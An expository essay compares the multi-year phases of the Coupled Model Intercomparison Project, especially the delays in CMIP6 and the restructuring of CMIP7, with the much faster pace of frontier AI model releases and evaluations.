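# Climate model intercomparison cycles and the pace of frontier AI releases

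## What the two fields compare, and what counts as a cycle

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is an international programme in which climate modelling centres run the same experiments on their own models and publish the output for comparison. Each phase takes years. Developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at their release) bring out new ones every few weeks or months, and companies, governments and independent evaluators try to compare them. Both groups want to know how models from different teams behave under the same conditions, but those comparing AI models have much less time to find out.

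### Climate models, and why centres compare them

A coupled climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, land surface, ocean and sea ice together. *Climate Modeling*, an introduction from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, explains the procedure. The program divides the globe into a three-dimensional grid of cells. It calculates how fast each cell is warming or cooling, assumes that this rate holds for some length of time, updates the values and repeats. "Coupled" means that the components exchange heat, water and momentum during the run, so the ocean and the air affect each other. Modellers use simpler formulas to approximate processes too small for the grid, especially clouds.

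Teams choose different approximations, and their results can differ a good deal. Covey, AchutaRao and colleagues (2003), in *An Overview of Results from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, recall that when modellers doubled the carbon dioxide in models of the late 1980s, the warming ranged from roughly 1.5 to 4.5°C. Subtle differences in how each model handled clouds and other small-scale phenomena caused this spread.

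In an intercomparison, researchers run different models through the same set of experiments or tests and compare the results. This can reveal the spread between models, which a centre that tests only its own model cannot see, let alone trace to its source. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, a history of the project by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, credits such exercises with two changes in climate science. Modelling groups agreed to follow one experimental design, and they opened their output to outside researchers, where previously each group and its close collaborators had mostly analysed their own. In the late 1980s a project called FANGIO imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 atmospheric model configurations, and its organisers concluded that clouds were the main reason the models differed in their sensitivity to warming. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison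 Project (AMIP) followed, giving every participant the sea surface temperatures and sea ice of 1979 to 1988 and examining how each simulated atmosphere responded.

Climate model intercomparisons have always standardized conditions only to a degree. In the early CMIP control runs, which hold outside influences constant, Covey and colleagues found carbon dioxide concentrations from 290 to 345 parts per million and several values for the strength of sunlight. A common experiment also doesn't explain the differences it reveals between models. Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, complain that free access to CMIP output encouraged analysts to treat models as black boxes, in work that rarely helped improve them.

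CMIP extended the AMIP idea to models with a responsive ocean. Researchers designed its first phase after a workshop in October 1994. Planning began in 1995, the year Covey and colleagues give for CMIP's founding, and operations began in 1996. The Working Group on Coupled Modelling, which now oversees CMIP, dates from April 1997. CMIP1 had a single experiment and about a gigabyte of output. CMIP3 had twelve experiments and opened its data to anyone. By March 2020, CMIP6 had 322 experiments and more than 16 petabytes of output. The organisers skipped CMIP4 as a formal phase, partly so that the next phase's number would match the fifth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The seventh phase is now under way.

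### Frontier models, and what a test of one involves

Most frontier AI models are large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text and which respond to instructions with text, code or commands to other software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines frontier models for evaluators as those with cutting-edge capabilities. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, once enough better ones exist.

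Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the basic terms of AI testing in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and criteria for success, such as repairing a bug or cancelling a booking. Each attempt at a task is a trial. A grader scores the attempt, and can be code that checks whether the repaired program works, a second language model with a written marking scheme, or a human expert. Code is fast and cheap but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Human experts are slow and expensive, but evaluators use their judgments to calibrate the other graders.

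The harness is the software that surrounds an AI model during a test, including its tools, memory handling and limits on time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Anthropic separates the agent harness, which lets a model act on its surroundings, from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records the attempts and adds up the scores. A result therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and if both change at once, researchers cannot attribute the difference to either one.

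Evaluators also have to run each task more than once, because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success per trial. If the trials are independent, the agent has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing three trials in a row and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of passing at least one of the three. A published score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many attempts it is based on and how the evaluator combined them.

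The Network advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but to be more flexible about how they obtain those answers. Testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly shows little about what it could do with a better one. To find the limit of each model's ability, evaluators may have to adjust the prompt to the model, giving up some of the uniformity that makes an intercomparison easy to read.

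In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026. NIST has also started what looks like a small intercomparison, the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme in which developers' models are tested on unseen data with common metrics and scoring (Defense One, 2026). It begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which is much narrower than a general comparison of frontier models.

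### Four durations

When people complain that comparison is too slow, they could mean any of four lengths of time, and shortening one may not shorten the others.

The *interval between model versions* is the time from one model to its successor from the same team. The UK Met Office entered HadCM2 in CMIP1 and added its successor, HadCM3, in CMIP2. The interval is the time between those two models, regardless of CMIP's timetable. The AI equivalent is the time between Claude Opus 4.5 and the next Opus model. Across the AI industry, these intervals last weeks or months.

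The *time to run the tests* includes computing time and the time people need to restart whatever fails. AMIP required ten simulated years, and according to Durack and colleagues, many groups had never before run their model for longer than one. The years of a climate simulation are hard to run in parallel because each step starts from the values of the step before. An AI evaluator who gives an agent 50 tasks three times each has 150 separate trials and can run many of them at once. With enough computing capacity, the whole set might take little longer than its slowest trial.

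*Evaluation lag* is the time from an evaluator's first access to a model to the publication of a usable result. Outside analysts in CMIP usually work only from a model's output, so their lag starts when they receive it. Durack and colleagues date the start of CMIP2 operations to 1999. Brief extracts from the overview by Covey and colleagues appeared in the 2001 IPCC report, and the full overview came out in 2003, so the lag was roughly two or four years, depending on which counts as usable. For AI, Anthropic reports from experience, without measurements, that product teams with tests ready when a new model appears can switch to it in days, while teams with none face weeks of testing. These teams are deciding for themselves and need not publish anything, but the comparison suggests that much of the lag depends on work evaluators could finish before the model exists.

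The *useful life of the test* is how long a test keeps revealing differences that matter. The AMIP experiment has lasted more than three decades and is still one of the baseline experiments that every participant in CMIP's seventh phase must run. AI tests have much shorter useful lives. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems that a model must repair, and Anthropic reports that scores on it rose from 40% to above 80% in a single year. At that rate, scores would have reached the maximum within another year. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.

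Faster computers shorten the time needed to run the tests, but they may barely reduce the evaluation lag if most of that lag is spent agreeing on a design, arranging access, checking odd results and writing up. They also don't keep a test useful for longer. If a developer releases models more often, the evaluator's lag stays the same, but more releases fall within it.

### When a comparison arrives too late

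A comparison is useful only if it arrives while people still rely on the models in it. Climate comparisons have also come too late, though the deadline they missed was usually that of an assessment report. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues describe CMIP2+, an extension that required much more detailed output from modelling groups. The extra work was considerable, only 12 complete sets of output came in, and the exercise finished too late for the IPCC's third report in 2001. The IPCC had also commissioned 40 emission scenarios for that report but didn't approve them until 2000, so most modelling groups had time to run only two.

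Durack and colleagues note that the output of CMIP2+ supported a thorough appraisal of climate models for the US Department of Energy. Results that are too late for one purpose can still serve another when the models remain in use. AI evaluators have less leeway for late results, because new releases can displace a model before anyone has finished studying it.

Lead tenure, the time a model holds the top place on a stated measure before another passes it, is one way to quantify the window. If a model leads for eight weeks and a careful comparison takes ten, another model will have passed it by the time readers see the results. Lead tenure is an imperfect proxy for how long people rely on a model, since a business may keep using one long after a rival has overtaken it, and a developer may rely on an internal model before its public release. It also depends on the measure, since a model can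 lead in coding while trailing in mathematics. Lead tenure is less useful in climate science. Covey and colleagues report that the average across models often matches observations better than any individual model does, so a model that doesn't rank first on any measure can still contribute.

If evaluators cannot complete each comparison fast enough as a separate project, they can run a rolling intercomparison, which has no closing date. They test each new model when it appears and add it to the existing results. Whether this could deliver results on frontier AI models in time depends on all four durations and on who needs the results.

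### One Earth, and tests that people write

Climate modellers check their models against the Earth's climate, which does not depend on anyone's choice of questions, while AI evaluators check theirs against questions that people have chosen. When Covey and colleagues compared simulations of the present-day climate, the global average surface temperature ranged from below 12°C in some models to above 16°C in others. The observed value for the second half of the twentieth century was between 13.5 and 14.0°C. Several models were plainly wrong, and disputing the fairness of the test would not change that.

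Observations also have errors. Covey and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in measured global rainfall may be as large as the spread among the models, and they mention a revision that cut one estimate of peak ocean heat transport in the Southern Hemisphere by nearly half. Some CMIP experiments have no observed counterpart. CMIP2, which is meant to compare the models with one another, raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year, forcing the climate nearly twice as strongly as people had in recent decades.

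The observational record also keeps growing. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, report that seven more years of observations have accumulated since CMIP6. They also report that observed trends in sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean are at the edge of or outside the range that CMIP6 models simulated. A climate model that fits the older observations well can still fit the newer ones poorly, even though no one has designed a harder test.

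People write the tasks used to test AI models, and they sometimes make mistakes. According to Anthropic, an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that an agent could fail because the checking code expected a file in a location that the instructions never mentioned. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. A model may also have trained on the test questions, in which case its score partly reflects that exposure. Even a flawless set of tasks may not measure the ability it claims to measure, a problem that evaluators call a lack of construct validity.

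A rolling intercomparison of AI models would therefore have to update its tests as well as its list of models. Scores on a new test are not directly comparable with scores on the one it replaces, and older models may no longer be available to run on the new test.

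## CMIP6: what filled the years between design and assessment

The sixth phase of CMIP took about eight years. Planning began in 2013, and the IPCC's Working Group I, which assesses the physical science of climate change, published its report drawing on the results in August 2021. Climate models ran CMIP6 experiments for only part of that time. Much of the rest was spent agreeing on which experiments to run, preparing the input data and waiting for others to finish their work.

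### Agreeing on the experiments

The CMIP Panel, the small group of scientists who coordinate the project, started with two years of consultation. It surveyed researchers about CMIP5 and met with the modelling centres and the people who use their output, as its members Eyring, Bony and colleagues (2016) describe in *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design*. The panel published a draft design in early 2014 and took comments until mid-September.

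In April 2014, while comments were still coming in, the panel invited researchers to propose model intercomparison projects, or MIPs. Each MIP is a set of experiments on one subject, such as clouds, monsoons or ice sheets. The panel received close to 30 proposals. That October the panel, the centres and the MIPs agreed on ten criteria for endorsement. One required about eight modelling centres to commit to running all of a project's highest-priority experiments. The panel judged the revised proposals in summer 2015 and endorsed 21 of them. It submitted its protocol paper in December 2015, and the journal published it on 26 May 2016, just under six months later.

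The protocol required every model to complete the DECK, a set of four baseline experiments: the AMIP experiment, a control run with conditions held at those of 1850, the 1% a year rise in carbon dioxide familiar from CMIP2, and an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Each model also had to simulate the historical period from 1850 to 2014. Together these runs required at least 1,001 simulated years per model, not counting the spin-up, a settling period before the control run that can last several hundred simulated years. In addition, 17 of the endorsed projects proposed around 190 experiments totalling 40,000 simulated years, about half of them top priority. The other four projects only analysed additional output.

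### Waiting for the forcings

Before a centre can simulate the past, it needs forcings, the input data that drive the simulation. Eyring and colleagues list eight groups for the historical runs, including greenhouse gas concentrations, land use, solar output and volcanic aerosol. They strongly preferred that all centres use the same data, so that nobody would mistake differences in the inputs for differences between the models.

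The panel expected the historical forcings before mid-2016 and those for future scenarios by the end of that year. According to CMIP's March 2019 slides, *Status of the Coupled Model*, the panel made its first official release by December 2016, around half a year late. Two more releases followed on 22 May and 20 September 2017, according to slides from the World Climate Research Programme, to which CMIP belongs. The third release came 16 months after the protocol paper.

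Usable emissions files dated June and July 2016 were already in circulation, but they contained errors. February emissions, for example, were 8 to 9% too high. WCRP called the corrections relatively small and recommended the new files for any simulation that had not yet begun. The teams preparing the future scenarios planned to match the corrected data, so a centre that had started early with the old files would get a small jump in its inputs in 2015, when the scenarios take over from the historical run. Centres could avoid this by waiting for the corrected files.

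Delays also spread because the experiments depend on one another. A centre first spins up its model under 1850 conditions and then starts the control run. The historical run branches from the control run, and the scenarios continue from where the historical run ends. One late dataset, such as land use, can delay the whole sequence.

The supply of forcings was also fragile. According to the 2019 slides, the datasets were the work of individual people, and CMIP set up a project to curate them only in April 2016, a month before the protocol paper came out. At the end of the same March 2019 workshop, CMIP organisers recommended making the work institutional and more continuous, partly so that it would no longer depend on single points of failure.

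### Simulation, publication and analysis

Modelling centres publish their output on the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), a distributed archive with data centres in several countries. Once the first models' output was available there, researchers could start analysing it while other centres were still running their simulations.

Eyring and colleagues expected most centres to finish within a few years and the analysis to continue for a decade or more. In March 2019 researchers met in Barcelona for a CMIP6 analysis workshop. That same week, CMIP's parent working group was still reviewing progress on forcings, data requests and documentation (WCRP, 2019). In 2018 the organisers had expected that authors would need to submit papers for the Working Group I report by early 2020. That left a little over two years from the third release of forcings to run the models, publish the output, analyse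 it and write the papers.

In *CMIP6 Update*, Durack (2022) counted 10 petabytes of distinct data in the CMIP6 archive in December 2020 and 13.6 petabytes in November 2022, excluding the copies that data centres keep of each other's holdings. About a quarter of the later total was therefore growth after December 2020, most of which came too late to influence a report due the following August.

| Stage of CMIP6 | Dates | Duration | What had to come first |
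|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation and choice of projects | 2013 to summer 2015 | about two and a half years | the review of CMIP5 |
| Protocol paper | December 2015 to May 2016 | just under six months | the choice of projects |
| Official releases of historical forcings | December 2016 to September 2017 | about nine months, after a delay of about six | work by the separate dataset teams |
| Simulation and publication on ESGF | expected from 2016, archive still growing in November 2022 | about six years | forcings, a list of variables to save and a finished model |
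| Analysis papers | under way by March 2019 | about a year for papers meant for Working Group I, a decade or more for the rest | published output |
| Working Group I report | August 2021 | about a year and a half after the expected deadline for papers | the papers |

### How long is a phase?

The usual figure for a CMIP phase is six to seven years. Whether it holds up depends on what one measures.

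| Marker | CMIP5 to CMIP6 | CMIP6 to CMIP7 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the protocol paper | about 4 years (2012 to 2016) | 9 years and 4 months (May 2016 to October 2025) |
| Last year of the historical simulation | 9 years (2005 to 2014) | 7 years (2014 to 2021) |
| IPCC Working Group I report | 8 years (2013 to 2021) | seventh report still to come |

Only one of these five intervals falls within the range. The gaps between the protocol papers are four years and then more than nine. The first gap is debatable, because Eyring and colleagues also cite a written specification of the CMIP5 experiments from 2009, which would make it seven years.

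The usual figure is a reasonable average for the programme over decades, but a poor guide to when the next phase will arrive. The two gaps between protocol papers average just under seven years, and the Working Group I reports of 2001, 2007, 2013 and 2021 came out an average of 6.7 years apart.

The markers also matter to different people. A modelling centre plans around the protocol, while someone testing models against recent weather cares about the last year of the historical run. The historical period in CMIP7 ends in 2021, although the protocol paper appeared in October 2025. Dunne and colleagues explain that estimates of short-lived pollutants become more uncertain for later years. The gap between the last simulated year and the protocol paper grew from 17 months in CMIP6 to 45 months in CMIP7.

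An evaluation lag starts only when analysts get the output, so none of these intervals is one. The last forcing release came two years and a few months before the expected deadline for Working Group I papers. The centres also had to run their historical simulations in that period, so the evaluation lag for those papers must have been much shorter. Comparing an AI evaluation that takes weeks with a CMIP phase that takes seven years exaggerates the difference, because the seven years include designing the test and preparing its inputs.

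### One timeline for 22 projects

Counts of the endorsed projects differ slightly. The 2016 protocol lists 21, and Durack records two additions in March 2018, which fits the 23 in the 2019 slides. Dunne and colleagues give 22. The projects used the same models and forcings and a single data request.

The data request lists the variables that a centre must save from each experiment and how often to save them. A climate model calculates far more than anyone can store, so a centre has to decide in advance what to keep. If it saves only monthly mean rainfall and a project turns out to need hourly values, it may have to run the experiment again. Each project could request variables from the DECK and the historical run as well as from its own experiments, so the output saved from even these baseline experiments depended on what all the projects wanted. Eyring and colleagues warned that any project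 joining after the panel had finalised the request would have to manage with the output already listed or ask centres to search their internal archives.

Centres thus had good reason to wait for a complete list, and CMIP had to line up the projects, the forcings and the data request on what Dunne and colleagues call "a single timeline". When work cannot start until every contribution is in, the slowest contributor sets the starting date, even if the other 21 are early.

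A common deadline gets harder to meet with each added participant, even if all of them are reliable. If each of eight forcing teams has a 90% chance of delivering on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all eight deliver on time is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Under the same assumptions, the chance that 22 projects all settle their requirements by a given date is 0.9²², or about 10%. The 90% figure is invented, and real delays are often not independent because they share a cause.

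The request kept changing. Dingley, O'Rourke and colleagues (2024), in *CMIP Annual Report 2023-2024*, name the frequent revisions as one of three main burdens on modelling centres, along with the long list of experiments and the late historical forcings. They add that the overload led to data errors and substandard documentation, which took up data users' time as well.

The panel had designed CMIP6 to avoid a rigid schedule. During the consultation, some centres had complained that CMIP's stop-and-start phases were distorting how they developed their models. The panel responded by giving the projects more autonomy, making participation in them voluntary, and keeping the DECK stable so that centres could run it whenever they finished a new model. That probably helped with the DECK, which centres largely run anyway. But the endorsed projects still needed common inputs and a common list of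 outputs. Dunne and colleagues report that when CMIP presented all the projects' requirements together, centres came to see them as one monolithic request. The organisers concluded from the 2019 workshop that the new structure had succeeded, but that core experiments should move to a separate and faster timescale.

### The pull of the IPCC deadline

A shared set of inputs would have slowed CMIP6 even if nobody had been waiting for the results. The IPCC's sixth assessment added time pressure. Dunne and colleagues write that centres were eager to complete all their simulations in time for it, and that this mixed up the schedules of research, assessment and climate services.

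An assessment needs some results by a fixed date, especially projections under different emission scenarios, but a project on how models respond to volcanic eruptions can be just as useful to researchers a year later. The panel knew this and had said that some experiments might not be finished until after CMIP6 ended. But a centre that wants its model to appear in the IPCC report has little reason to delay any experiment until afterwards, so experiments with no real deadline competed with urgent ones for the same staff and computers. The project's purpose also became less clear. The protocol paper organises CMIP6 around three research questions and lists support for the IPCC among the expected benefits, while the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) says in *Climate simulations for the model intercomparison project CMIP6* (2021) that WCRP initiated CMIP6 for the sixth assessment.

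Despite the rush, not everyone got results in time. In June 2022 Working Group I of the IPCC (2022) presented its lessons for CMIP7, which included the timing of simulations, publications and assessment. It noted that Working Group II, which assesses the impacts of climate change, had still used CMIP5 in the sixth assessment. Impact researchers often need regional detail, which regional modellers can't produce until a global model has supplied the large-scale conditions, so impact researchers are among the last to get their data. Working Group III, which assesses ways to limit climate change, also received emulators late. Emulators are simple models that imitate the full ones using a tiny fraction of the computing.

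The IPCC's dates also changed. The *Summary of the Changes to the AR6 Schedule* (2022) records that the IPCC moved the approval meeting for the Working Group III report from January to March 2022 and delayed the main review of the final synthesis report by about six months. Governments agreed to the Working Group III changes in May 2021, when the first report was three months from publication, so the extra time could not help the modellers who had hurried to get their results into it.

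### Why evaluation came late

After a centre publishes its output, someone still has to evaluate the model. According to Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues (2026) in *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track*, centres evaluate their models during development but usually publish the results only after finalising the model and completing the key simulations. The findings often come too late for assessment reports, and they reach the planners and businesses that want to use them even later.

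The results are also hard to put together. They are spread over technical reports and journal articles, some of them behind paywalls, and each centre chooses its own methods. A reader who wants to know which of ten models simulates rainfall best may find that one centre reports the average error against a satellite dataset for one period, while another reports the correlation with rain-gauge records for a different period. Even if both numbers are correct, the reader can't tell from them which model is better, and has to download the output of all ten models and redo the evaluation.

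Many people worked with the CMIP6 data. Durack reports that by November 2022 users had downloaded 36 petabytes of it, more than two and a half times the amount of distinct data in the archive. Much of this work was surely research that no standard evaluation could replace, but some must have been different groups repeating the same basic checks.

Software for common evaluation existed throughout CMIP6. The Earth System Model Evaluation Tool (ESMValTool) and the PCMDI Metrics Package calculate standard comparisons between models and observations. But Hoffman and colleagues point out that evaluation packages lacked shared standards, so running even one could require a lot of manual work.

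### The plan for routine evaluation

The CMIP Panel had wanted faster evaluation from the start. In the 2016 protocol paper, Eyring and colleagues described an infrastructure, then under development, that would run evaluation packages whenever a centre added experiments to the ESGF archive. Users and modelling centres would learn about a model's strengths and weaknesses sooner than in CMIP5, including whether old errors had survived into new models. The panel meant this to complement ordinary research. Eyring and others returned to the idea in 2019, and Hoffman and colleagues describe that vision as a strong motivation for the Rapid Evaluation Framework (REF), the automatic evaluation system for CMIP7.

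CMIP6 partly achieved routine model evaluation. By March 2019, WCRP (2019) was directing people to a public website where they could follow ESMValTool results for CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. In December 2020, Eyring (2020) told the parent working group that routine evaluation was "established in CMIP6", citing that website and the PCMDI package. Authors also used ESMValTool in several chapters of the Working Group I report.

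"Established" seems too strong, at least if it means what the 2016 plan promised. Eyring was a leading author of both the plan and ESMValTool, so this was not a neutral judgment. When WCRP surveyed the CMIP community between January and March 2022, respondents asked for evaluation tools that would run alongside the ESGF as part of publishing the data, with a display of the results. They probably did not already have this. CMIP6 had produced working software and a place to view results, but evaluation did not yet run automatically each time data were published.

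### What the community asked for in 2022

The CMIP6 community survey drew 318 responses, and the most common complaint was about late forcings. O'Rourke (2022), in *CMIP6 Community Survey Outcomes*, reports that 45% of respondents were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the delays, and that late scenario forcings caused particular trouble because of the IPCC deadline. O'Rourke directs the CMIP International Project Office, which supports the project's organisers.

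Respondents wanted a central, properly funded supply of forcings with time for quality control, and they estimated that producing the datasets takes about three years. If that is right, forcing teams that started only when the panel chose the projects in summer 2015 would have finished in 2018, less than two years before the papers for Working Group I were due. To make the process faster, the teams would have to start before the experiments are settled or keep their datasets continuously up to date.

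Respondents felt that the data request was too long and complicated and had gone through too many versions. They also found it laborious to convert output into the standard format and to check whether new simulations had appeared. Their wish list included a simpler request, automated processing on the ESGF, more computing power close to the data, and stable funding. About half were still downloading data and analysing it locally.

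They were much happier with the science. Some 87% were satisfied or very satisfied with the choice of DECK experiments, and only 14% were dissatisfied with the size of CMIP6. Respondents said that the number of projects and experiments had burdened the centres, but they also suggested new projects. This helps explain how CMIP6 got so large, since each addition has its own supporters while the centres carry the combined workload. The sample may also understate some problems, since 85% of respondents worked in high-income countries and nearly half were in Europe. Groups that lacked the staff to take part in CMIP6 were less likely to answer a survey about it.

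Respondents complained about the pressure of the IPCC deadline but still wanted the DECK, the historical runs and the scenarios to stay aligned with the IPCC cycle, with permanent support for the parts that had caused delays. For the specialist projects, they suggested less central coordination and schedules that no longer followed the IPCC's.

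## CMIP7: separate timetables in place of one deadline

The CMIP Panel adopted much of what the survey respondents had suggested. In CMIP7, the specialist projects set their own dates, and only a limited set of experiments is still meant to meet the IPCC's dates. By late 2026, this had removed some of the old delays, but others had returned almost unchanged.

### Four parts with their own dates

Dunne and colleagues split what had been one large package into a standing DECK, regularly updated forcings, independent community projects and small "fast tracks".

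The DECK is still the entry requirement, but it now includes the historical simulation, which CMIP6 required separately, and three short experiments that CMIP6 only encouraged. The short experiments hold the sea surface and sea ice at the model's own pre-industrial state and measure how much an atmospheric change, such as quadrupled carbon dioxide, alters the planet's energy balance before the ocean has time to warm. Many newer models can also take carbon dioxide emissions as input and calculate how much stays in the air, so the DECK now has emissions-driven versions of the control and historical runs.

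The organisers intend to update and extend the forcings during CMIP7, instead of preparing them once for the whole phase as they did before. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) says that CMIP plans to extend the historical data beyond 2021, to 2025 and perhaps further.

The panel no longer endorses community projects. CMIP lists 42 registered projects, which can use its data standards, archive and advice, and set their own schedules. In June 2026 CMIP (2026) told modelling centres that, after the first stage of production, projects could also make separate data requests, listing the output variables they want, subject only to technical requirements.

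A fast track is a small set of experiments taken from the community projects to meet a particular need. The first is the Assessment Fast Track, meant for the next IPCC report, other assessments, and researchers who use global simulations to produce regional detail or estimate impacts. It contains experiments on clouds and the carbon cycle, runs that change one influence on the climate at a time, and the future scenarios. All of it is optional, so a centre can take part in CMIP7 by running only the DECK.

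### What "continuous" means

Dunne and colleagues describe a move from "punctuated phasing into more continuous support". CMIP promises to keep its protocols, forcings, data standards and archive available and up to date. The protocol becomes a document on a website, with numbered versions that centres can check for corrections.

CMIP7 doesn't require continuous participation. One of its three stated goals is to allow "episodic and punctuated participation". No one commits to comparing each new model version with all the others when it appears. The panel also discourages community projects from repeating CMIP6 experiments with new models, partly because of the carbon footprint.

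The design also does not rank models. While planning CMIP7, the panel considered choosing models in advance for particular experiments, to save computing and staff time after more than 100 models had contributed to CMIP6, but decided against it. A model's response to future forcing is unknown until someone has run it, and similarity between models was a poor guide. Two CMIP6 models, CESM2 and NorESM2-LM, have very similar atmospheric components, but their equilibrium climate sensitivities (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) were 5.2°C and 2.5°C, among the highest and lowest in CMIP6.

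Selection after the runs is easier to defend, and Dunne and colleagues say it has worked well for users who know exactly what they need. But they cite evidence that as evaluators add more measures, the models' overall scores converge and the weighting becomes more arbitrary. A single ranking would hide most of what makes the comparison useful.

The DECK is the closest CMIP comes to a rolling intercomparison, since a centre can run it whenever it finishes a new model and publish the output alongside that of older ones. When the forcings change, however, some of the difference between a new model's historical run and a CMIP6 run may come from the revised inputs. The idealised carbon dioxide experiments are less affected because they compare each model with its own control run.

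### How long the DECK takes to run

Four DECK experiments use the full coupled model, and they make up most of the computing.

| Coupled experiment | Simulated years | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Control run under 1850 conditions | 400 | after spin-up |
| Abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide | 300 | control year 101 |
| Carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year | 150 | control year 101 |
| Historical run, 1850 to 2021 | 172 | control year 101 |
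| Total | 1,022 | |

A model that simulates ten years a day would take 1,022 ÷ 10, or about 102 days, to run the four experiments one after another. But the last three branch from the control run after its first 100 years, so a centre with enough computing capacity can start them all on day 10 while the control run continues. The control run and the quadrupling experiment each have 300 years to run from that point, so both finish on day 40. The other two finish earlier.

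A future scenario continues from the end of the historical run and covers the 79 years to 2100, so it needs 100 + 172 + 79 = 351 simulated years in sequence, or 35 days. On these assumptions, a centre could have its first projection before finishing the DECK.

The atmosphere-only experiments don't change the schedule. AMIP now covers 43 years and can start on the first day because it uses observed sea temperatures. Each of the three new experiments simulates 30 years, which takes three days. They bring the DECK to 1,155 simulated years, about 15% more than the minimum for CMIP6. A centre may stop the quadrupling experiment after 150 years, since the extension to 300 is only recommended. That reduces the computing, but the control run still takes 40 days. Running both the concentration-driven and emissions-driven versions adds a second control run and a second historical run, which can run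 alongside the first pair if the computer has capacity.

Ten years a day is an assumption. Real speeds depend on the model's resolution, on how many processes it simulates and on the computer.

| Simulated years per day | Days, one experiment at a time | Days, side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 511 | 200 |
| 5 | 204 | 80 |
| 10 | 102 | 40 |
| 20 | 51 | 20 |

CMIP7 may produce better numbers. To estimate the phase's carbon footprint, CMIP has asked centres to report the simulated years and processor hours of their experiments, and invited them to add measures of how fast their models run.

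These durations leave out the spin-up before the control run. Some parts of the system take millennia of model time to settle. The years have to run in sequence, so at ten model years a day, 1,000 years of spin-up takes 100 days and 3,000 years takes 300. CMIP sets no minimum length for the spin-up, but Dunne and colleagues suggest that the remaining drift in surface temperature should ideally be well below 1°C per century, because a larger drift could be mistaken for a response to the forcing.

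A centre can start its spin-up before the final inputs are ready. In January 2025 CMIP offered a preliminary volcanic dataset and said that centres starting their spin-up with it should see only minor effects from later updates. If the final inputs differ much, the model has to settle again.

The Assessment Fast Track requires more simulation than the DECK for a centre that attempts all of it. The minimum lengths that Dunne and colleagues list add up to about 4,500 coupled years, plus some 1,600 years of atmosphere-only or land-only runs. Together, these are only about 15% of the 40,000 simulated years proposed for CMIP6. Many of the simulations repeat one experiment from different starting conditions, so they can run at the same time. If each copy of the model simulates ten years a day, the coupled part takes 450 days for a centre that can run one copy at a time and about 45 for one that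 can run ten.

Computing can therefore delay a centre by several months, or by more than a year if its model is slow or its spin-up is long. It can't explain the nine years and four months between the CMIP6 and CMIP7 protocol papers, or the 19 months between the choice of the fast-track experiments and the release of a full set of historical forcings.

### From first proposal to first data

Choosing the experiments went quickly. A CMIP task team proposed a first set in September 2023 and consulted the modelling centres and the wider community in two rounds. According to CMIP, its parent working group endorsed the final selection in March 2024. In CMIP6, consultation and selection took about two and a half years. This comparison somewhat overstates CMIP7's speed, because the community survey had already supplied much advice by 2022. Still, choosing a short optional list is surely easier than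 settling the demands of more than 20 projects.

The data request followed in November 2024. Version 1.2, released on 1 April 2025, was supposed to finalise its content. Smaller corrections continued into June 2026, and some could be a nuisance even when they didn't change the science. Centres that convert their output to the standard format at the end can easily fix a variable's name, but those that write the final files while the model is running can't change them once production has started.

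The forcings again caused the most trouble. The volcanic dataset released in January 2025 was missing values for part of the upper atmosphere after the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo. Researchers also questioned whether it spread the effect of the 1963 Agung eruption too evenly between the hemispheres, when most of it should have been in the south. Correcting the volcanic data meant restarting the simulations that produce the ozone data, so the ozone and nitrogen deposition datasets were delayed too. Models that calculate their own atmospheric chemistry don't need those two datasets, and in March CMIP had told the centres running them that everything they needed was available. The other centres had to wait until October.

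When CMIP announced the volcanic correction in May 2025, it acknowledged the disruption and said there would be no further updates, only retractions. The full set of historical forcings was available on 29 October. On 12 February 2026 CMIP announced a new version of the historical ozone data, because a community member had noticed a jump between the control and historical files. The correction raised historical ozone by about 10%. CMIP's leaders recommended that centres using these data repeat their control, historical and other affected runs if they could. Four days later they told centres to use the old version's ozone for the control run instead. For a model that simulates ten years a day, repeating the historical run alone takes about 17 days.

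In March 2026 CMIP corrected an error in the nitrogen data but told centres they need not repeat simulations they had already run. CMIP7 models will therefore not all have identical inputs. Accepting this to keep the schedule is probably sensible, provided that analysts can see which version each centre used.

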